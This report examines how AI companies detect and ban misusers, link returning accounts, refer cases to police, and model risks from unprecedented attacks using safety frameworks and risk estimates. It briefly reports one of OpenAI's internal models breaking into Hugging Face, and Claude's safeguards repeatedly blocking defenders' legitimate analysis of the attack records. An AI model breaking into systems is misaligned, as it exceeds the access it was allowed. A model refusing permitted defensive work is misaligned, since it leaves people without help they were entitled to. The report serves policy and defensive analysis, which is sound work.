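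A company could estimate a base rate by reviewing a random sample of accounts, including ones that its detectors never flagged. Misuse is rare, so a simple random sample would waste most of the reviewers' time. Sampling flagged and unflagged accounts separately is more efficient. Suppose a service has 10,000 flagged accounts and 9,990,000 others. Reviewers check 1,000 of the flagged accounts and find 50 misusers, which implies about 500 among all the flagged ones. They also check 100,000 unflagged accounts and find five, which implies about 500 more among the rest.

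In that example the detectors miss half of the misusers, which no collection of case studies could reveal. The estimate for unflagged accounts is rough because it rests on only five cases, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 160 to 1,170. Reviewing so many ordinary accounts would also be expensive and would intrude on the privacy of people who did nothing suspicious. Reviewers would still miss anyone whose requests look innocent one account at a time, such as a weapons group in Yemen that split its work across sessions to hide its purpose.

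## Recognizing banned users who return

A company can use a person's record only if it recognizes the person. US financial advisers have to register under their own names, but someone banned from an AI service can try to return with a new account. OpenAI reports in *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* that some people it has banned for illegal activity try this, and that its investigators look for them.

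A user's record of misuse usually begins with an automated flag. Some flags come from comparing uploads with known material. For example, companies check for child sexual abuse images using hashes, which are digital fingerprints of files that investigators have already identified. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the US clearinghouse for such cases, and about five in six came from hash matches. Known images probably make up a smaller share of the abuse images people upload, because new ones are harder to detect. Most other flags require a judgment about meaning. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes classifiers, which are versions of Claude, that each check for one kind of violation during the conversation.

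Human reviewers at OpenAI then assess the flag. Cases with signs of serious real-world harm get a longer investigation that includes rating the risk against structured criteria. The company can refer a case to the police even if the user hasn't named a target, a method and a time. Banned users can appeal. Searching for a banned person's other accounts is often called account linking.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

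On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, shot her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed an educational assistant and five students at her former school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the company's decisions in a letter to Canada's minister of artificial intelligence (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system had detected the shooter's first account, and human reviewers considered both a ban and a referral to the police. OpenAI banned the account but didn't refer it, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". The company's system for detecting banned users who open new accounts missed her second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public.

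O'Leary promised that OpenAI would improve how it detects repeat violators, prioritizing the most dangerous, and would periodically review how sensitive its automated tools are to signs of violence. OpenAI would also set up direct contacts with the Canadian police. It had already made its referral criteria more flexible, and O'Leary wrote that the company would report the June account if it discovered the account today.

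The June decision is now in dispute. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026, alleging that the review team had recommended telling the police and that the company's leaders refused. The allegation relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). No court has tested the allegation. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, reports that OpenAI refused the province's request for the shooter's conversations. Outsiders therefore can't judge how alarming the conversations were.

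The case shows that a banned user can return unnoticed even when the company has a system to prevent it, and that someone banned over signs of violence can go on to kill. It doesn't show how often either happens. If a company had banned 500 people for violent conversations and one of them later killed someone, the rate would be 1 in 500, and watching them all closely would be easy to justify. With 50,000 bans, the rate would be 1 in 50,000, and watching them all would be harder to justify. OpenAI hasn't published the number of such bans, and banned users who never hurt anyone don't make the news.

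It is also unclear whether recognizing the second account would have prevented the shooting. Nothing public shows what she used it for, and she would still have had her guns if OpenAI had closed it. Her return could have prompted OpenAI to reconsider a referral, but many banned users presumably come back just to use a chatbot. If harmless users return as readily as dangerous ones, a second account is weak evidence of danger.

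The province has a stronger argument about the referral. It claims in its lawsuit that a single phone call could have prevented the tragedy. But CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that the police had already dealt with the shooter several times and had apprehended her under the Mental Health Act more than once. A report from OpenAI might have given them the one fact they lacked, or it might have made no difference.

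### Referrals to the police

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no breakdown by country, type of threat or outcome, and no figure for an earlier quarter. Readers therefore cannot tell how much the more flexible criteria raised the number. For comparison, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of the year. The two counts measure different things, but OpenAI apparently now contacts the police on its own initiative more often than governments ask it for content.

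OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and links to two news stories as support. One is about a Brazilian farmer who allegedly spent two months telling ChatGPT how he planned to murder his eight-year-old son and attack the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty and that investigators received only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved the boy's life or jailed a man for things he would never have done, and there is rarely proof either way in such cases.

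The same announcement included milder measures that depend on a user's recent behavior. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation that fixates on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such endings, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). A mistaken pause harms an innocent user much less than a ban or a visit from the police, so OpenAI can justify acting on weaker evidence.

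The company has promised a public safety report every six months from early 2027, but hasn't committed to including particular figures. To estimate recidivism, outsiders would need to know how many people it bans for each kind of misuse, how many of them it later recognizes, and how many of those misuse the service again.

### How often a flag is right

Two numbers describe the accuracy of a test for dangerous users. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous users whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of harmless users whom it leaves alone. A test that scored 99% on both would be remarkably good at judging people's intentions. Yet most of its flags could still be wrong, depending on whom the company tests. This table uses the hypothetical service from the first section:

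| People tested | Dangerous | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million users | 1,000 | 990 | 99,990 | about 1% |
| 2,000 previously banned users | 100 | 99 | 19 | about 84% |

Bayes' rule gives the same result. The test flags 99% of dangerous users and 1% of harmless ones, so its likelihood ratio is 99. A flag therefore raises the odds that a user is dangerous from 1:9,999 to about 1:101 among all users, and from 1:19 to about 5:1 among banned users.

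Whether a 1% success rate is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. At five minutes each, reviewing the 100,980 flags in the top row would take about 8,400 hours, or a year's work for four to five full-time reviewers. A service with ten million users can probably staff that, and the search finds ten times as many dangerous people as the one limited to banned users. But if every flag led directly to a ban, the company would shut out almost 100,000 harmless people, and referring them all to the police would be worse.

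The 84% figure assumes that all 2,000 banned users have returned and that the company recognizes every one. In the earlier example, only 400 returned, 100 of them to misuse the service. With perfect recognition, the test would flag 99 of those 100 and 3 of the 300 others, so 97% of its flags would be right.

Errors in account linking greatly reduce this accuracy. Suppose a linking program correctly identifies 90% of the 400 returners but also wrongly links one in a thousand of the ten million other accounts. Its list would contain 360 returners and 10,000 people who were never banned. Applying the same test to everyone on the list would produce about 90 correct flags and 103 false ones, so only 47% of the flags would be correct. If the company skipped the test and banned everyone on the list, about 28 of every 29 bans would be of people it had never banned.

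### Evidence from Wikipedia

Researchers have studied real linking programs most thoroughly on Wikipedia, where volunteers keep public records of people who use several accounts. Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022), in *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, collected 8,551 cases in which moderators banned an account, its owner opened another, and moderators banned that one too. They trained programs to recognize the returning users from account details, editing habits and writing style.

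Given a returning user and an innocent newcomer soon after their accounts appeared, the program could pick out the returning user 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Matching an account to the right earlier one was much easier once someone had reported it for misbehavior. The program then scored 0.97 on a measure that equals 1 when the correct match always comes first. An AI company might therefore do better to link accounts after a new one raises suspicion than to screen everyone who signs up.

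Screening would also work less well in practice than in the experiment. The researchers compared each returner with about 42 innocent accounts on average, but their full collection had about 1,270 ordinary accounts per returner. At that ratio, the 85% would stay the same, but the odds that a given flag was right would be about thirty times worse.

Estimating how many banned users return is much harder. Dividing the 8,551 cases by the 1.35 million records of banned accounts that the researchers retrieved gives 0.6%. After filtering those records, they were left with 55,027 malicious accounts whose owners weren't known to have returned. The returners make up 13% of the two groups combined. Neither figure is a true rate, because the records count accounts rather than people and miss anyone who came back unnoticed. Niverthi and colleagues cite figures from Reddit suggesting that moderators there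 identify only 10% of ban evaders.

The data are more informative about who returns. Before their first ban, future evaders had typically been active for 18 days and made 15 edits, compared with four hours and three edits for other banned users. Many returned repeatedly. The researchers used only the first return by each person or group, but their records contained 32,661 returns, or almost four each. Blocking a returning user early could therefore prevent several later incidents, if AI misusers behave like Wikipedia vandals. That is a big assumption, because vandals often want an audience, while fraudsters usually just want the model's help.

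### Wrongful bans and privacy

On October 23, 2026, OpenAI closed a security researcher's account for "cyber abuse". He had been using OpenAI's tools to study the software in his own Samsung television, and he lost access to about $500 in credit. On November 3 the company restored the account and apologized, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026). An OpenAI researcher said that such blocks were mostly accidental and that the boundary was hard to draw. People who fix security flaws and people who exploit them both routinely take software apart, so a classifier trained on past attacks will tend to flag both.

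Appeals give a rough idea of how common wrongful bans are. Anthropic overturned 4.2% of the appeals it reported for the second half of 2024, and its published numbers for 2025 work out to about 3%. In the first half of 2026 it overturned 42,000 of 398,000 appeals, or 10.6%. If the same share of all 11.4 million bans in that period were mistaken, there would be about 1.2 million wrongful bans. The true number is probably lower, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. It could still be well above 42,000, since most wrongly banned users may have left without appealing. These figures cover bans of every kind, including those for using Claude from an unsupported country.

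Appeals can also fail. In mid-2026 a fault at OpenAI suspended some accounts, and the company restored them. In the forum thread *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, Madbaron (2026) complained of losing an appeal before the repair. An OpenAI employee replied that this ban came a day before the fault and that specialists had reviewed it by hand, so it may have been justified. The employee also said that support staff can't reopen a final decision, which would be a serious problem for anyone whose appeal had wrongly failed.

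Account linking makes a wrongful ban more damaging. If the researcher with the television had opened a second account to keep working, a linking program could have correctly identified him as a returning banned user. A second ban would then have looked better supported than the first, though the only new evidence resulted from the original mistake. He would also have raised the measured rate of recidivism. Companies can limit these effects by removing overturned bans from the record and by asking reviewers to reassess the original evidence before acting on a link.

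Linking also requires a company to keep information about people it no longer serves. The social network X may keep a suspended user's email address or phone number indefinitely to stop repeat offenders, according to a policy quoted by Dr_Jeff (2026) in *Banned users are prohibited from creating a new account*. An AI company could choose a shorter period if it knew how quickly the risk fell. Among financial advisers, the yearly chance of new misconduct dropped from 11% to 1.5% over eight years, so keeping every record forever would add little protection there. Some identifiers can also match the wrong person. Niverthi and colleagues note that two people in the same place can have the same internet address, so a ban on one student could make a classmate look like a returning user.

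### People whom a ban doesn't reach

A ban applies only on the services of the company that issues it. Binghamton University describes a 2021 study that matched accounts across social networks and found that people banned from Reddit or Twitter joined Gab or Parler, where moderation was looser. Niverthi and colleagues cite research in which users banned from Twitter became more active on Gab but lost their audience. Fraudsters who switch chatbots don't lose an audience, because they reach their victims elsewhere. Switching services may therefore be less of a setback for AI misusers than for people who post abuse.

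Companies could share information about the people they ban. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (November 2026) says that stopping child predators requires coordination across organizations, and links to Lantern, a program through which technology companies exchange warnings about accounts that break child-safety rules. Extending such exchanges to other misuse would help against actors like A2Z, the influence operation that moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. But it would also spread mistakes. If every AI company had copied OpenAI's ban of the security researcher, one classifier error would have locked him out of all of them. Companies can reduce that danger by sharing the evidence and letting each recipient decide for itself, or by starting with categories where errors are rare, such as hash matches.

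Sometimes the account holder isn't the person using the model. When someone uses a stolen API key, the provider sees the victim's account and history, and a ban hurts the victim as well as the thief. The Russian-speaking actor who attacked thirty AI companies used stolen keys. The provider should cancel the key and warn its owner, without adding the owner to a list of offenders.

Resellers create a similar problem on a larger scale. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 513 open-source projects that together repackage free access to 64 AI services for use through other software. About 93% of the projects began in 2026. Of the 62 services with available terms, 58 explicitly prohibit at least one of the practices involved. Many users presumably just want to avoid paying, and the study doesn't measure how many cause harm. But when several people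 share one account, its history doesn't describe any one of them, so a relative risk calculated from single-user accounts could badly mislead a reviewer.

People can use open-weight models without an account, because the developers publish the model itself and anyone with suitable computers can run it privately. The Chinese report on the banned researcher describes defenders doing this. After one of OpenAI's internal models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face's staff tried to analyze the attack with Claude. The safeguards often misclassified the attack records as an attack and blocked the analysis, so the staff ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on their own machines and reconstructed about 17,000 of the intruder's actions. An attacker can switch models just as easily, and no provider would then have flags or bans to help it recognize that person later.

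## Planning for attacks that have not yet happened

Bans, account linking and catalogs of exploited flaws all depend on earlier attacks, so they offer little protection against a first attempt by an unknown person using an untried method. AI companies prepare for such attempts with novelty-focused threat modeling, which starts from what a new capability would make possible rather than from recorded attacks. Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by the AI governance research organization GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar policies, which have also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

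### From an imagined harm to a threshold

The companies follow roughly the same steps. Staff name a severe harm and work out what ability a model would need to make it much more likely. They then test new models for that ability and add safeguards when a model seems to have it. The level of ability that triggers the safeguards is called a capability threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) explains that a risk threshold is instead an unacceptable likelihood or severity of harm, expressed as a number. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rely mainly on capability thresholds, presumably because they can test a model before release but can't measure the yearly chance of an attack that has never happened.

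OpenAI calls a harm severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It reserves its closest tracking for capabilities where it can identify a plausible route to such harm, measure the capability, and show that the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. The harm must also be "net new", meaning attackers couldn't cause it at the same scale or cost without frontier AI. This condition excludes most of what OpenAI's investigators find, since scammers and propagandists mostly add AI to work they were already doing. OpenAI handles those cases with other defenses.

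In biology and chemistry, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. One way to reach the "Critical" threshold is to help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. At that level, OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, then an upcoming model. It based this on test results and expert judgment, without waiting for anyone to misuse the model.

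Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets an alert threshold below each "critical capability level", so that staff can prepare before a model becomes dangerous. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges in one set but completed none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. Google concluded that the model had passed the alert threshold but not the critical level, and kept its cyber safeguards in place.

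### Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one such decision in detail. The two names refer to the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. Anthropic tests for two levels of chemical and biological capability. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training produce and use a known weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new one.

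Mythos 5.1 did well on most of the automated tests. For example, it scored 0.58 on a virology exam on which experts averaged 0.22. Human testers were less impressed. Biology experts gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for usefulness, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it zero. Testers also found that the model rarely produced new ideas and made mistakes that non-experts tended not to notice.

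In one defensive exercise, five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. The two teams that included specialists in plant disease scored slightly higher than the other three, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but every team used it, so the exercise didn't measure its effect.

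Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities, although it found this hard to establish, and concluded that the model fell short of CB-2. Anthropic still applied the extra restrictions on biology research it had chosen for the previous Mythos model. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that the CB-2 decision rests mostly on weaknesses that human testers observed. Each field had only a few testers, and the chemists' scores were far apart, so a different panel might have reached a different result. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes adding warning levels between the two thresholds, since companies already add protections before a model clearly crosses the higher one.

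### The role of past attempts

Past attempts somewhat influence these decisions, but mostly after a company has chosen which harms to worry about. Anthropic defines CB-1 and CB-2 by what a model can do, regardless of how many people have tried to build chemical or biological weapons with it. Once a model reaches CB-1, Anthropic applies protections that include intelligence about actual misusers. Anthropic (2026) revised the definition of CB-2 in May to better fit the threat it had in mind. OpenAI calls past deployments an important source of information about existing risks, but adds that harms that have never occurred may also need significant safeguards.

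Google uses past attacks more directly. To forecast how AI could affect cyber threats, its staff studied more than ten of the highest-impact cyberattacks of the previous 15 years, divided each into phases, and asked experts what each phase had cost and how much of it AI could automate. For biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google also drew on case studies, but it describes its estimates of harm as highly uncertain because there is so little historical data.

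Under Google's framework, the record of attempted misuse can also change how strong the safeguards must be. If the data suggest that few people try to misuse models at a given capability level, weaker safeguards may be enough. This is sensible if Google detects most attempts, but poor detection would also produce a low count and so justify weaker protection.

### The case for preparing early

The argument for defending against attacks nobody has made depends on three claims: rare events cause most of the harm, waiting to learn from the first one would be too harmful, and defenses take time to build.

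Terrorism in the United States fits the claim about rare events well. The September 11 attacks caused about 98% of US deaths from attacks by foreign-born terrorists since 1975. By the Cato Institute's figures, these terrorists killed about 20 people on US soil from 1975 through 2000, or less than one a year. An analyst who expected that average to continue would have underestimated the deaths in 2001 by a factor of several thousand.

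In Lampe and colleagues' data, the same attacks would barely change the worldwide total, so the 98% also reflects how few other attacks the United States suffered.

Aaron Clauset and Ryan Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, examined whether an attack of that size should have been a surprise. Their data covered more than 13,000 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007. The sizes follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large events are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. One curve that fits the larger attacks is a power law. For attacks that kill at least 10 people, it gives roughly

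chance of killing at least x people = (x/10)^(−1.4)

On this curve, an attack ten times as deadly is about 25 times as rare. An attack that kills at least 10 people has about a 1 in 2,600 chance of killing at least 2,749, the death toll in the data for the September 11 attack on New York. About 1,000 such attacks are on record, so the chance of at least one that large is about 32%. Using several curves, Clauset and Woodard put that chance between 11% and 35%. September 11 was therefore unlikely, but the other attacks on record gave no grounds for ruling it out.

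On the same curve, the deadliest tenth of these larger attacks would cause about half of their deaths, and the deadliest hundredth about a quarter. That supports preparing for extreme events, but more ordinary attacks would still cause a great deal of harm. The curve describes terrorism, mostly with guns and bombs, and nobody has shown that harm from AI misuse follows a similar one.

How much a defender can learn from a first attack depends on the kind of attack. A company can study the first hundred cases of a new romance scam and train a classifier on them. Those victims lose money, but later targets are better protected. Learning about engineered epidemics that way would kill far too many people. However, first attempts often fail. Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks failed, and they could have warned the authorities years before the sarin attack on the subway if anyone had recognized them.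 Defenders who get better at detecting failed attempts therefore have less need to imagine every attack in advance.

A company may need a safeguard before it can finish building it. Suppose a filter takes nine months to build and a model will become dangerous in six. A company that starts now has to delay the model's release by three months or accept three months of risk. If it waits until a test shows the danger, the delay or the risk lasts nine months. For open-weight models, the filter has to be ready before release, because the developer can't add it to copies that people have already downloaded.

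If these claims hold for a particular harm, some early preparation is justified. The right amount depends on how likely the attack is, which is hard to estimate when the record contains no examples.

### What ten quiet years can show

A count of zero doesn't mean that the rate is zero. Suppose that nobody has carried out a certain kind of attack in ten years, and that such attacks occur at random with a constant average of λ a year. The chance of seeing none in ten years is e^(−10λ). To find an upper limit, an analyst can look for the highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing nothing:

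e^(−10λ) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3/10 = 0.3

This is the rule of three, which also gave the upper limit for the released terrorists Hodwitz studied. After ten years without an attack, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3 attacks a year, or about one every three years.

To calculate an average estimate, analysts must assume which rates were plausible before they looked at the record. Those who want to assume little often use the Jeffreys prior, which favors low rates without excluding high ones. With this prior, the average estimate is the number of events plus 0.5, divided by the number of years. For ten years without an event, that is 0.05 events a year. If analysts instead assume that every rate was equally plausible, the estimate doubles to 0.1.

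| Method | Attacks a year after 10 quiet years | Expected deaths a year if each attack kills 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average of the record | 0 | 0 |
| Jeffreys prior, mean | 0.05 | 500 |
| All rates equally plausible, mean | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| Rule of three, upper limit | 0.3 | 3,000 |

All four rows use the same record, so the differences come from the method. An analyst who reports only one of these numbers hides most of the uncertainty. More years without an attack would reduce that uncertainty, but very slowly. Lowering the upper limit to one attack in 1,000 years would take 3,000 years without one.

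Ten years without an attack is weak evidence about the risk of catastrophes that were already unlikely. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates that certain AI capabilities could raise the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker from 0.15% to about 1%. The chance of a decade without such an epidemic is 98.5% at the lower rate and 90% at the higher one. That is a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 in favor of the lower rate, which would barely change anyone's view of which rate is correct.

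The United States had a real gap of this length from 2003 through 2012, when foreign-born terrorists killed nobody on US soil, according to the Cato Institute. An analyst who used only those ten years would have estimated 0.05 deadly attacks a year, with an upper limit of 0.3. At least five followed in the next seven years, beginning with the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013. This isn't quite a fair test of the method. The gap stands out in hindsight because an attack ended it, so an attack soon afterward was guaranteed. A sensible analyst would also have included the years before 2003. But the example shows how much the upper limit depends on the rate staying constant.

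AI companies' misuse records also contain counts of zero. Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, none of the misuse cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 involved its Fable or Mythos models. Attackers may have avoided those models, their stronger safeguards may have blocked attacks, or Anthropic may have missed or not published some cases. The rule of three can't distinguish between these explanations, because it assumes that every event would have appeared in the record.

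### Too many scenarios

Analysts can imagine more attacks than a budget can cover. A record with no attacks tests a whole list of imagined attacks much better than it tests any single one. Suppose an analyst lists 500 attacks that have never happened and gives each a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000. Each estimate looks modest, but together they predict an attack every two years, and the chance that none of the 500 would happen in ten years is under 1%. If the decade was quiet, the estimates are too high as a group, even though the record can't show which ones are wrong.

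Details can also make a scenario more persuasive while making it less likely. An attack that needs five separate steps, each with a 50% chance of success, succeeds about 3% of the time. A planner who describes each step vividly may still make the audience think the whole attack is probable. As the Shostack post warned, people tend to prioritize the threats that come to mind first, and a frightening story comes to mind easily.

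OpenAI's conditions for tracking a capability shorten the list, but they may also exclude serious threats that are hard to measure. The blogger thezvi objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the framework covers only specific, named dangers that the company can measure. But without a limit like this, the company would have no way to decide which threats to test for.

### The record of past forecasts

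Experts have often overestimated the chance of terrorism with weapons of mass destruction. Righetti reports that experts in a 2005 survey by US senator Richard Lugar put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. No nuclear explosion or deliberate epidemic followed. Insurgents in Iraq added chlorine to truck bombs in 2006 and 2007, but the explosions seem to have caused most of the deaths. Whether the predicted attack happened depends partly on whether those bombs count as chemical attacks. Even if they don't, events given a 50% chance should fail to happen about half the time, so one survey is weak evidence of bias.

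The Cato Institute lists other failed predictions. The political scientist Graham Allison predicted nuclear terrorism in the 1990s and again before 2010. After September 11, security experts warned of thousands of al-Qaeda operatives in the United States and a high probability that the group would use a weapon of mass destruction. Cato blames incentives, because Congress punishes officials who miss an attack but rarely those who predict one that never comes. This explanation is plausible, and AI safety staff may face similar pressure. But Cato chose these examples to argue against alarm, and a warning that leads people to prevent an attack also looks like a false alarm afterward.

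A deeper problem is that forecasters get almost no feedback. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, concluded in its 2009 report *Rare Events* that nobody can validate a predictive model of events that have never occurred, and that unvalidated models are unreliable. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but someone who gives an unprecedented attack a 1% chance each year could wait a lifetime without learning whether 1% was too high or too low.

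JASON's objection applies most strongly to the final probability. Researchers can still test individual steps of an imagined attack, for example by measuring whether AI helps a beginner do the laboratory work.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues (2026) tested that step directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory, using either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference of about one person.

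The AI group did somewhat better on most of the tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial therefore found no clear benefit from AI but could not rule out a moderate one.

A rough 95% interval for the difference in completing the whole set runs from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better. An increase of 10 points is therefore unlikely for these novices, tasks and models. But the trial was too small to rule out an improvement of 6 points, which would nearly double the completion rate. Very few people finished in either group, so even a large relative change would have involved only a handful of participants.

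The result is much better evidence about this route than an exam score because it measures what people did with the help they received. Google considered preliminary results from what appears to be the same trial when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro. Google's outside testers found a similar pattern in chemistry and biology, where the model saved time for technically trained users but gave less trained users minimal help and sometimes set them back.

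The trial provides little evidence about experts, who could recognize a model's mistakes, or about other parts of an attack, such as planning. Real attackers could also spend longer on the work than the participants did, though they might not have a working laboratory. Hong and colleagues tested only models available in mid-2025, about a year before Anthropic was assessing Mythos 5.1. Repeating the same tasks with newer models would show whether the benefit has grown, with the internet group's 6.6% as the base rate.

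## Risk models that adjust historical rates for AI

A laboratory trial can measure how much AI helps with one step of an attack, but defenders also need to know how that help changes the risk of the whole attack. Some researchers calculate this with a risk model. They break the attack into parts, take a historical rate for each part, estimate how AI changes that rate, and multiply the adjusted rates.

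### SaferAI's model of cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied this method to nine kinds of cyberattack. SaferAI, an organization that works on AI risk management, led the project. For each kind of attack, the model calculates

expected loss per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

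In a hypothetical example, 1,000 attackers each try ten times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected loss is $100 million a year. If AI raises the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the loss per success by 20% each, and the chance of success from 2% to 3%, the expected loss rises to $259 million, about 2.6 times as much, even though no single factor rises by more than half.

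The model divides an attack into as many as 14 tactics from the ATT&CK catalog and assumes that the attacker must succeed at every one, so it multiplies the chances of success for each tactic to get the overall chance. If AI raises the chance for each of five tactics from 70% to 80%, the overall chance nearly doubles, from 17% to 33%.

The baseline is the risk without useful AI. The team took it from government agencies, police, security companies and the press, mostly using figures from before attackers widely adopted AI. These sources contain little information on failed attacks, so the number of attempts and the success rate are especially hard to find. An analyst who updated the baseline with attacks from 2026 and then added an estimate of AI's effect would count part of that effect twice, because many of those attackers already used AI.

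To estimate that effect, the team used two hacking benchmarks. Cybench has 40 competition puzzles and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached looked at tasks of increasing difficulty and estimated, for each one, what would happen if attackers had an AI that could solve it. They gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two. They then discussed their disagreements and estimated again.

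Each expert made 50 estimates for one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five invented experts, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

Finally, a computer picked one expert at random, drew a value from each of that expert's ranges, multiplied the values, and repeated the process many times. This method, called a Monte Carlo simulation, produces a range of possible losses instead of a single figure. Using one expert's ranges at a time keeps a pessimist's estimates from cancelling out an optimist's.

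| Attacker's skill (1 = amateur, 5 = leading state) | Attack | Expected loss with the AI of late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing and business email fraud | Higher (largest rise) |
| 2 | Data theft with purchased passwords | Higher |
| 2 | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | Higher |
| 3 | Flooding a service with traffic | Higher |
| 3 | Ransomware against small companies | Higher |
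| 3 | Ransomware against large companies | Lower |
| 4 | Sabotage of a small infrastructure site | Higher |
| 4 | Sabotage of a large infrastructure site | Higher |
| 5 | Espionage | Lower |

Seven of the nine scenarios showed uplift, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the team chose only scenarios in which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference. In the scenario that both simulated and human experts assessed, the two groups' probabilities were within 6% of each other on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The increase in total risk based on the human experts' estimates was sometimes more than ten times the increase based on the simulated experts' estimates.

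The two decreases are also doubtful. The simulated experts argued that the AI of the time would get in the way of skilled attackers, which is possible. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, and this can lower an average even when the best guess goes up. For quantities, the model calculates the average as

(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline has a lowest value of 1, a best guess of 10 and a highest value of 100, for an average of 23.5. A simulated expert who thinks AI helps might answer 5, 12 and 20. These values raise the best guess by a fifth but lower the average to about 12. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this effect and advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

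They consider the model more useful for comparisons, such as which factor contributes most to a change in risk. The largest contributor varied by scenario, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. A defense that only limited how often each attacker could try would therefore not address the largest source of the increase. The model leaves out improvements in defenses and assumes that attackers get past the AI's safeguards.

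The "AI of late 2025" in the table could solve 55% of Cybench tasks and 12.5% of BountyBench tasks. The team also modeled an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks, and the estimated risks were considerably higher. The second AI is probably closer to today's models, given that OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra.

### When the baseline is zero

The method is hard to apply when nobody has attempted the attack before. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. The baseline numbers of attackers and attempts are both zero, and zero multiplied by any uplift is still zero. An analyst would have to choose new numbers instead of adjusting old ones.

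The team treats an entirely novel kind of attack as a separate problem, which it says would need a different approach. With the uranium plant, the analyst at least knows which attack to ask about, but can't list the steps of an attack that nobody has thought of.

Replacing a historical rate of zero with a small positive rate only partly helps, because the forecast then depends on the choice of prior. After ten years without an attack, the average estimate is 0.05 attacks a year under one prior and 0.1 under another. If experts think AI makes the attack ten times as likely, the forecast is one attack every two years under the first prior and one every year under the second.

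A better option is to break the unprecedented attack into parts for which there is historical data. Nobody has ever started an epidemic as an act of terrorism, but there are records of how many people have biology degrees, how long terrorists take to prepare attacks, and how many people natural epidemics kill.

### Righetti's model of bioterrorism

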